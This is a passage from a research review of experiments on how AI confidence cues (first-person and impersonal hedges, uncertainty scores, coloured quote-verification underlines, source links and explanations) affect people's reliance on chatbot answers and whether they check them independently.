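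Participants' overconfidence may also reflect the choice of questions. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers picked many questions that were hard for the models. gpt-4o-mini correctly answered 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A participant who expected the AI to be as reliable as it was on the larger set would have looked overconfident.

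The study measured judgements of accuracy, not independent verification. The researchers told participants with trivia questions not to look up the answers, and did not ask them for answers of their own. Participants with multiple-choice questions did give their own answers, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording made participants better at recognising doubtful answers, but it did not make their final answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the doubtful ones.

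### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to hedged AI answers when they can also look things up. In their preregistered experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four questions. Microsoft's Copilot had generated the text of these answers in July 2023. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge in place of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

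| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Final accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Reported using their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9%* |

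An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with plain answers. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and questions.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges moved both in the same direction, but not significantly. The two hedging groups differed significantly only in willingness to use the AI, not in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. Impersonal hedges seemed to have the stronger effect when plain and hedged answers were compared within each group. Agreement fell from 84.7% on plain answers to 70.9% on hedged ones with impersonal hedges, and from 79.5% to 73.4% with first-person hedges, though the second drop was not significant.

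Hedges had a far smaller effect in the study by Kim and colleagues than in the game by Zhou and colleagues, where hedged openings cut reliance by about 80 points. The players in the game had only those openings to judge by, while Kim and colleagues' participants had a full answer, its sources and the web.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

In an exploratory analysis outside their published plan, Kim and colleagues reported participants' accuracy separately for questions the AI answered correctly and those it got wrong. On questions with two possible answers, anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer, so these figures can be converted into rates of agreement with the AI.

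| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group with plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI (gave the same answer unprompted) | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. People who saw a hedged wrong answer from the AI still gave that answer about half the time, compared with 35% of the time for people who had not seen the AI's answer.

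The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge contained no information about whether the answer was right. People became more reluctant to accept hedged answers, but no better at telling whether they were right. In the first-person group, the rates imply almost the same sensitivity (*d′*) for plain answers (1.26) as for hedged ones (1.29), while the criterion (*c*) moved from −0.79 to −0.59. In the impersonal group, *d′* fell from 1.18 to 0.91 and *c* moved from −1.04 to −0.50.

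Accuracy still rose because the AI was wrong half the time and people with a search engine did better without the AI. In that situation, almost anything that makes people rely less on the AI helps. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right, so hedges of this kind placed at random would start to lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%.

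### Did hedges lead people to other sources?

The three groups with AI answers did not differ significantly on two measures of checking: how often they clicked a link and how often they said they had searched the web. Without the statistical adjustment, people in each group clicked a link on between 31% and 35% of questions.

In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones, a significant difference. But recorded link clicks were slightly lower for hedged answers (9.9% against 14.3% after adjustment), though not significantly. In the impersonal group, participants reported searching for 26.9% of hedged answers and 19.2% of plain ones, which was not a significant difference, but they spent longer on hedged answers (2.2 minutes against 1.8). When the AI hedged, people in both groups were less likely to say they had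 based their answer on it.

Participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources 64% to 72% of the time, about twice as often as they opened one. This difference may arise because people count different things as reading a source. One participant said that if the title of a link agreed with the AI, they took the answer to be right.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Most of the 186 people who saw hedges thought it had been unable to answer a particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), which may be why they were less willing to use it. Others thought the AI wanted to seem human or avoid liability, and people who read a hedge as a legal precaution have little reason to check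 the answer.

### Hedges that know which statements are wrong

Hedges should help more if they appear mainly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, finds and places it. The person can see the target pattern but not the AI's board, so they depend on the AI's messages to learn whether it took the right piece. 210 people in Britain took the role of the person describing the pieces and judged a series of the AI's moves. For each move, they rated how likely it was to be correct and chose whether to accept it, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the wrong piece about 64% of the time.

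Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The values of *d′* and *c* follow from the average acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Message with a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
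| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

People could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all with the original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. A precise description of the piece helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

In the third version, the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves was 34%, down from 59% with the description alone, while acceptance of right moves did not change significantly (79% to 74%). People shown this version did about as well as those who could see the board.

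A real system cannot place hedges by checking which of its statements are wrong, so the fourth version used the model's own estimates. The researchers prompted the model separately for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one, and added a hedge if the entropy of those probabilities exceeded 1.34, roughly the uncertainty between four equally likely pieces. This rule hedged 42 of the moves that participants judged, 29 of them wrong and 13 right.

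Poelitz and colleagues describe these hedges by their precision:

precision = hedged statements that are wrong ÷ all hedged statements

Here, 29 of the 42 hedged moves were wrong, a precision of 69%, compared with 100% for the hedges that used the right answers. Precision covers only hedged statements, so it doesn't show how many errors went unhedged. It also has to be compared with the AI's overall error rate. Because 64% of these moves were wrong, hedges placed at random would have had a precision of about 64%, and 69% is barely better. For a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, a precision of 69% would be excellent.

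Acceptance of the 29 hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the 13 hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%, but the paper reports no significance test for this drop. At these rates, someone who judged all 42 moves would accept about five fewer wrong moves and about five fewer right ones, so the hedges would bring no net gain.

The signal detection values show the same pattern across all the moves. Both sets of hedges made people about equally reluctant to accept a move (*c* was −0.14 and −0.13), but *d′* was 0.98 with accurate hedges and 0.25 with the model's hedges. *d′* was also lower with the model's hedges than with the description alone, though that difference was not significant in the paper's tests.

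The study is close to a worst case for realistic hedges, because the model's stated confidence in its chosen piece separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance on the moves used (AUC 0.5). Across all the recorded moves, the AUC was 0.65. Realistic hedges should work better in a system with more informative confidence estimates. Participants also only reported what they would do, and their choices had no effect on the puzzle.

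Further tests by Poelitz and colleagues on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 indicate that hedges based on a model's entropy would miss many of the errors it makes when some pieces look alike. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, errors rose sharply but entropy barely changed, because the models often chose the wrong look-alike with almost as much confidence as the right piece. Vaguer instructions also led to more errors, but entropy rose clearly, so hedges based on it could have warned people.

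The models also seldom expressed doubt unprompted. When they had an image of the board, they asked which piece was meant in 3% to 16% of cases, depending on the model, and gave a general hedge in less than 1%. Users may not mind the lack of hedges. Participants who saw the original messages rated the interaction as the smoothest (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 with accurate hedges), although they had accepted 78% of the wrong moves.

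### The same phrase in different settings

A phrase such as "I think it's" has no fixed meaning. In a second paper, *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used their trivia game to study what changes the meaning of such phrases, in three experiments with 50 people each.

**Usual tone.** In one study, participants played with two AI systems that both used mid-level phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one system otherwise sounded certain and the other hedged. People relied on these phrases about 5 points less often when they came from the confident system. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20%. A mid-level phrase sounds like a warning beside "I'm certain" but reassuring beside "I'm not sure", so two systems could use it with equal accuracy and still get different reactions.

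Frequent hedging also discourages people from using a system. Only 40% of participants were willing to work with the hedging system again, compared with 74% for the confident one. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when first-person hedges appeared on half of the answers.

Hedges may also change how people treat answers without them. In the puzzle study, when some wrong moves carried accurate hedges, acceptance of the other wrong moves fell as well, from 51% to 37%. With the model's own hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The paper reports no tests of these two changes, so it is unclear whether occasional hedges make people more careful in general or make unhedged answers look safe.

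People relied more on answers about mathematics than on answers about law, whatever the wording. The reliance rates for mathematics and law were, respectively, 90% and 83% with confident phrases, 59% and 50% with mid-level ones, and 15% and 7% with hedges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be good at calculation. The difference may also arise because the alternative in the game was to look the answer up, and a question about polynomials is harder to look up than a legal term.

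**Warmth.** In the third experiment, one of two otherwise identical systems began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of its warmth by 33% on average but reliance by only about 2%. The paper's summary also reports that people rely 30% more on systems they consider more competent. That figure is a correlation, based on comparing groups of participants who formed different impressions of the same system, so it doesn't show that a greeting or any other design change would increase reliance by 30%.

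These experiments on wording were all in English, with participants in the United States or Britain. Speakers of other languages use hedges differently, so a literal translation of "I'm not sure, but" could express more or less doubt than the original. Most of the answers tested were also short or came down to a single claim. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that when a long response has several doubtful passages, users still have to work out which passages matter for their task and what to do about them in the time they have.

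## Whether cues make people check for themselves

Independent verification means checking an AI answer against something other than the AI that gave it, such as a web page or a doctor. Researchers seldom measure it. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list in their review examined reliance, but only six examined verification.

"Checking" can also mean very different things. Suppose someone doubts a chatbot's claim that listeriosis symptoms start within two weeks:

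| Measure | What the person does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Says they would look it up | Whether they ever do |
| Self-report | Says afterwards that they looked it up | What they count as looking it up |
| Light inspection | Rests the pointer on a citation to see its title | Whether they read or even noticed it |
| Opening a source | Opens the linked page | Whether they find the relevant passage and understand it |
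| Correct verdict | Works out whether "two weeks" is right | Whether the source or something else led them there |

Few people open a source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of interaction with references, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. In the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reported reading the linked sources about twice as often as they actually opened one.

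Checking an answer with a second chatbot is a borderline case of independent verification. The second chatbot is a different AI, but it may have been trained on the same texts and repeat the same mistake. Asking the first chatbot "Are you sure?" is not independent verification.

### Two opposed predictions

A confidence cue could prompt people to check an answer by showing that it may be wrong. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted to use the cue to decide "how much research I should put in myself". A cue could also lead people to skip checking if they feel that the system has already done it for them.

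In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one participant who saw an overall uncertainty score wrote that "at around 50%, I had to really dig". But another, who saw a score for each step of the argument, did not check because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information".

The same person can search after a low confidence score and skip the search after a high one. If the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, checks might become more useful even while their number stays the same or falls. Researchers therefore need to know which answers people checked as well as how many.

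### Underlines that compare quotes with their sources

*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a cue can draw people's attention to sources. In the study, 26 creative professionals, including journalists and documentary film-makers, developed climate stories with an AI that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person spent 20 minutes with a plain version of the system and 20 minutes with a version that had extra features. Half started with the plain version.

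Both versions had numbered citation badges. Hovering over a badge showed details of the document, and clicking the badge opened it. The second version also had a 3D graph of the document collection and underlined each quote in green, yellow or red. Clicking a quote opened the document at the exact passage.

The colours came from a separate program, not from the language model's confidence. The program searched the document for the quote and scored it 1 for an exact match, 0.4 to 1 for a partial match, and less than 0.4 if it found only scattered keywords. Green started at 0.8 and yellow at 0.4. A green underline therefore meant that the words were in the document, not that they were true. One participant complained of "outdated sources", and an accurate quote from an outdated report would still be green.

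The colour warnings were nearly always right. Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 quotes with yellow or red scores and found that 79 were wrong. The AI had made up 37 of these, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. The researchers did not review the other 1,256 quotes, so the number of errors that the program missed is unknown.

| Average per participant | Plain version | With underlines | p |
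|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations | 3.46 | 21.35 | < 0.001 |
| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.256 |
| Views shorter than 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.040 |
| Views of 30 seconds or more | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.069 |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | 0.036 |
| Ease of checking (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.38 | 0.673 |

The sixfold rise in hovers is less impressive than it looks, because the underlines gave people many more places to hover. Of the 555 hovers in the version with underlines, 525 (94.6%) were on the underlines, which the plain version did not have. The other 30 were on citation badges, about 1.2 per person, down from 3.46 in the plain version. Some hovers on underlines may have replaced hovers on badges, and others may have come from people moving the pointer across the text as they read.

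The colours seem to have directed attention. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, low-confidence underlines got an average of 3.24 hovers each and high-confidence ones got 0.86. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out anyone who ignored the warnings completely.

It is less clear that people read the sources. With the underlines, 17 of the 26 opened at least one document, compared with 11 in the plain version, but the average number of documents opened did not rise significantly. The number of short views did rise significantly, and since a click led straight to the quoted passage, a short view may have been enough to check it. But the logs may lack the length of many views, because short and long views in the plain version total only 0.97 per person, although people opened an average of 1.77 documents. Four participants said that the time limit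 had kept them from checking more.

People interacted more with citations but did not find checking easier, which Xu and colleagues call a "verification paradox". They suggest that the underlines prompted people to check without realising it. A simpler explanation is that people don't regard hovering as checking. Trust also rose, perhaps because about 94% of the quotes scored well enough for a green underline. One participant said seeing a score of 100% increased their trust. That trust may have been justified for most quotes, but Xu and colleagues report no measure of whether people kept the fabricated ones out of their stories.

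The experiment also can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the clickable quotes. The graph probably mattered little, since only six people clicked on anything in it.

### Why step scores had a different effect

In the medical experiment, step scores reduced both link clicks and web searches. One possible reason for the contrast is that each coloured underline took people to a passage the AI had not written, while the step scores offered more of the model's own arguments and estimates. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue in their review that sources make checking easier, while explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

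This can't be the full explanation, because the overall score and the shaded words didn't point people to outside evidence either, yet they did not significantly reduce checking. Perhaps only the step scores gave people enough to read in place of a source.

The tasks also differed. People with medical questions were looking for a definite answer, and without any cue they clicked a link on more than half of the questions, so a cue had plenty of room to reduce checking. The storytellers were looking for ideas under a time limit. They opened about one document for every five queries to the AI in the plain version, and about one for every three with the underlines. A cue can more easily raise checking when people check so little without it.

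The experiments' results also differ less than the hovers suggest. The one measure they share is source opening, which fell significantly with step scores and did not change significantly with underlines. No study here tested the difference directly by giving people both kinds of cue in both kinds of task.

### Checking with a search engine at hand

People may not use outside evidence even when they can easily get it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot showed no confidence cue, so the experiment tested what people do when they have to decide for themselves what needs checking.

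Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited at least one ordinary website (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for each of the six questions, 63 never visited one, and the remaining 54 did so for some questions but not others. But when Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. More people described themselves as selective than were selective in their use of ordinary websites.

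The figures from a statistical model of these visits also imply that, after accounting for measures such as trust and familiarity, about 90% of the remaining variation was between people and practically none was between questions. Participants were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

The choice of questions may have hidden some selectivity in when people check. Yazan and colleagues chose all six to be difficult for chatbots, and people might well treat an obscure question differently from an easy one. Participants were more likely to visit websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, which hints at such selectivity. A good confidence cue could show people which questions are hard. But participants rated difficulty after answering, so a search that contradicted the chatbot may have led to the rating rather than the reverse.

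People still relied too much on the chatbot even though they had access to search. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to agree with wrong answers. A warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and enthusiastic phrases, increased agreement with wrong answers but had no significant effect on checking.

### Which sources helped

Yazan and colleagues found in their experiment that visits to other AI sources, but not to ordinary websites, predicted higher accuracy. They suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to web search, though two further results weaken that suggestion.

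First, participants who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but a given participant was no more accurate on the questions where they used more of them than usual. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task. Second, using other AI sources predicted accuracy when the chatbot was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. These sources seem to have helped people accept right answers more than catch errors, and catching errors is the main purpose of verification.

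Web search did poorly partly because of how the researchers built the questions. For each one, they had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results. For example, it named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who checked the answer but stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot would still have been wrong.

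Yazan and colleagues think many participants stopped searching after finding one source that matched the chatbot's answer, because they had seen that answer first and one match seemed enough. Searching can work much better when the web is less misleading, as it did for the people who answered Kim and colleagues' medical questions without the AI.

How well people can judge what they find also matters. People who were more familiar with AI and chatbot terms did not check more often but were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A cue that prompts more people to use a search engine may therefore do little for those who can't tell which result to believe.

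The participants probably checked more than people do in everyday life. Most people dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording their visits and had a search button in front of them.

### A button for checking

A study from Penn State and the University of Georgia made checking much easier. As McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes it, 477 people thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list and got false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Participants saw one of four versions:

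- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button they could press to see whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which they had to press before they could continue

Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. The icon alone did not lower it, which fits the finding by Blanchard and colleagues that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. When pressing was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. That rate is high compared with clicks on references, but the rest accepted or rejected a medical claim without pressing the button.

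In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar conclude that acting on an opportunity to verify makes people find false information less credible. The results for the required button are better evidence than those for the optional one, because people who chose to press the optional button may already have been suspicious. Since all the information was false, the experiment can't show whether the button helped people tell true answers from false ones.

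The icon was only a general warning, so the study does not show whether more people would have pressed the optional button if a low score had appeared beside it.

### Checking in real conversations

Participants in experiments know they are being studied. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined ordinary use. They analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. Users had shared one collection publicly and had agreed to contribute the other to research.

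A language model sorted the users' messages. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), "challenging" meant disputing the answer, and "accepting" meant carrying on without doing either. Users responded to a claim or recommendation in 368,644 messages, and checked or challenged it in 28.7% of them.

Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without wording about uncertainty, adjusting for factors such as topic, model and length. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after uncertain wording, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 10 users checked an answer for every 100 who accepted it, a factor of 1.10 would mean 11 checked it for every 100 who accepted it. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, uncertain wording was associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and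 less challenging (0.86).

The wording may not have caused these small differences. Chatbots probably hedge more on difficult questions, and users may have more to ask about those anyway. But the method could also hide a real effect. It detected uncertainty by searching for listed phrases, which appeared in 62% of the answers from the chatbot Grok, so it probably counted many routine qualifications that few readers would take as a warning.

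The larger problem is that these records contain only what people typed to the chatbot. Someone who read a hedge, confirmed the answer with a web search and continued the conversation would count as accepting the answer, while someone who only asked the chatbot "Are you sure?" would count as checking. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about independent verification, which people in Warren and colleagues' study said was their usual way of checking.

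The records suggest that real users often have less to check answers against than participants in experiments. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The gap may be smaller than this, because the phrase lists picked up some false matches and the saved conversations may have lost some links. Still, when an answer doesn't provide a source, a hedge is unlikely to lead users to check one unless they are willing to search for it.

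Checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations, and about a fifth of the variation lay between conversations. The topic, the type of request and the chatbot's wording predicted only a little of what a user did next. This roughly fits the laboratory finding by Yazan and colleagues that checking depends heavily on the person, but the variation here was measured between conversations rather than people, and some conversations may just have contained worse answers.

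### Trust and the habit of checking

If people check answers out of habit, a cue that changes their trust may not change how much they check. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and found practically no correlation between general trust in a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (0.01, margin of error −0.15 to 0.17). About 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. Some described checking as routine, including one who usually trusted the answers but wrote, "i always check the response".

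This seems to contradict Yazan and colleagues, who found that trust strongly predicted fewer visits to other sources. The difference may come from how each study measured trust and checking. Pyae asked one question about each, and people who like to think of themselves as careful may say they check whether or not they do. Yazan and colleagues recorded visits to web pages, but they measured trust only after the task, when checking could already have changed it.

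Pyae's result is also sensitive to five people who gave the same response to every item. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, and the margin of error included a modest negative relationship (down to −0.28). Most participants were young and studied or worked in computing or engineering, so they may have had firmer habits than other users.

People were more selective about what they said they always checked: 68% named factual content and 52% numbers, but only 37% creative ideas. These choices depend on the type of content, which users can see without a confidence cue. Pyae also asked what would make people confident enough not to double-check, and the most common answer was sources. Some people therefore want sources so that they can stop checking, and a row of links or green underlines could give them that confidence without their opening any of the documents.

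## Several cues shown together

A chatbot may put a hedge, a percentage and a row of links on the same answer, but most experiments vary one cue at a time. Their results don't show how people will respond to two cues together, because one cue can change the effect of another.

### Additive, redundant and opposing effects

The combined effect of two cues is the change they produce together, compared with showing neither. To explain it, researchers also need to know what each cue does alone. A factorial experiment provides this by testing every combination. A visual indicator and a hedge have four combinations: neither, the indicator only, the hedge only, and both. The interaction is the difference between the indicator's effect with a hedge and its effect without one:

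interaction = (both − hedge only) − (indicator only − neither)

Here are three invented results, given as the share of answers that people check against an outside source:

| Pattern | Wording | No visual indicator | Visual indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Plain | 20% | 25% |
| | Hedged | 30% | 35% |
| Redundant | Plain | 20% | 35% |
| | Hedged | 35% | 35% |
| Opposing | Plain | 20% | 45% |
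| | Hedged | 50% | 35% |

In the additive case, the indicator raises checking by 5 points and the hedge by 10, and together they raise it by 15, so the interaction is zero. In the redundant case, either cue alone raises checking as much as the pair does, and the interaction is −15 points. In the opposing case, each cue works well alone, but the pair leads to less checking than either one, and the interaction is −40 points. This might happen if, for instance, people feel that a system with two warnings has already checked the answer.

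An experiment that compared the pair only with a plain answer would find in all three cases that the pair raises checking from 20% to 35%. A designer could not use that result to decide whether to keep the hedge, because removing it would lower checking to 25% in the first case, leave it at 35% in the second and raise it to 45% in the third.

Interactions between cues are also hard to detect. If each participant sees only one combination of cues, a study needs about four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an equally large average effect of one cue.

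### Few direct tests

No published experiment seems to have tested a visual indicator alone, a hedge alone, both together and neither, while recording both whether users agreed with wrong answers and whether they verified answers independently. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Twenty examined explanations, and only three varied how confident the AI appeared. One changed the wording, another changed a numerical score, and the third showed clearly right or wrong responses with or without a statement of confidence. None of the three compared wording with numbers.

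The review probably missed some relevant work, because its search required phrases such as "trust measurement" and many studies of reliance don't use them. Of the 33 studies in the review, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, so readers might have learned little about behaviour even from a comparison of wording and numbers.

Some later studies combined cues. Warren and colleagues included screenshots with both source icons and confident or doubtful wording, but measured only perceptions. Xu and colleagues combined coloured underlines with clickable quotes, but didn't test the two cues separately.

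Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, tested highlighted words with and without a second cue. The highlights marked the words in a news item that had most influenced an AI's verdict, not how confident the AI was. People ended up agreeing with about 61% of wrong verdicts whether they saw the verdict alone or with all the highlights at once. They agreed with fewer wrong verdicts when the highlights appeared one after another with a "boundary cue", which was meant to discourage people from following wrong verdicts. But they may also have agreed with fewer right verdicts, and the statistical evidence for either change was weak.

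### A percentage with and without an explanation

The closest thing to a direct test is an earlier experiment by some of the researchers behind the screenshot study. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict of "true" or "false" came with a certainty percentage. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could also open, in the same window, the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

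One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which described where the documents and the claim agreed or conflicted. A third read an explanation of the verdict itself.

| | Percentage only | With uncertainty explained | With verdict explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 71% | 76% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 32% | 39% |
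| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 55%* | 57%* |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1–5) | 3.32 | 3.80* | 3.88* |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.70 |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group shown only a percentage. The confidence ratings come from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which appears to report further results from the same experiment.

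Adding an explanation to the percentage reduced checking by more than 25 points but did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Sensitivity (*d′*) was close to 1.0 in all three groups. The explanations often quoted or summarised the documents, so many people may have learned enough from the explanation or a single document. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, step scores also reduced checking, but people did not agree with the AI more often.

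The experiment didn't measure perceived calibration. The closest it came was asking people to rate the explanations and their own confidence. People found the explanations more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict and percentage, although they didn't use the verdicts any better. Their confidence was almost the same whether the AI was right (5.8) or wrong (5.7).

Every group saw a percentage, so these results show the effect of adding words to a percentage, but not how words work alone or what the percentage contributes. An explanation of uncertainty is also much longer than a hedge and gives reasons, which users may read instead of a source. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" gives them no reasons to read, so it might not reduce checking in the same way.

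### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested two other features of AI answers, explanations and source links, in a full factorial experiment. The 308 American participants each received eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question correctly or incorrectly, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. They could open the links but were told not to search the web.

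The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. The values of *d′* and *c* below are calculated from the average acceptance rates.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
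| Sensitivity (*d′*) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Clicked a source when the AI was right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Clicked a source when the AI was wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |

When answers had neither explanations nor sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. Explanations mainly lowered people's criterion for accepting an answer, so they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources mainly raised sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

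As with step scores and coloured underlines, the difference is probably due in part to where the text comes from. The model's explanation supports its answer even when the answer is wrong, but a source can contradict the answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer when a source contradicted it. The sources in the experiment were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that cites poor ones.

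Participants clicked a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. At these rates, slightly more than half of the improvement over having no links came from the quarter of cases with a click. Opening the source may not have caused all of that improvement, because people who click may be more careful in general.

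Links may also have changed how people saw the answers without them. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and 28 because it had no explanation. Everyone saw answers with and without these features, so a missing one could look like a warning. Missing sources would mean less to someone whose chatbot never provides them.

Explanations alone raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points, and sources alone lowered it by 10.0. If these effects simply added up, acceptance with both would be 72.8%. It was 76.9%, but the interaction was not significant. Two cues can therefore have opposite effects without any interaction, and here the explanation cancelled most of the reduction from the sources.

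Which combination works best depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, people would reach an accuracy of 52.6% with sources only and 51.5% with both features. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would reach 65.1% with sources only and 68.5% with both. Sources alone work better until the AI is right about 57% of the time.

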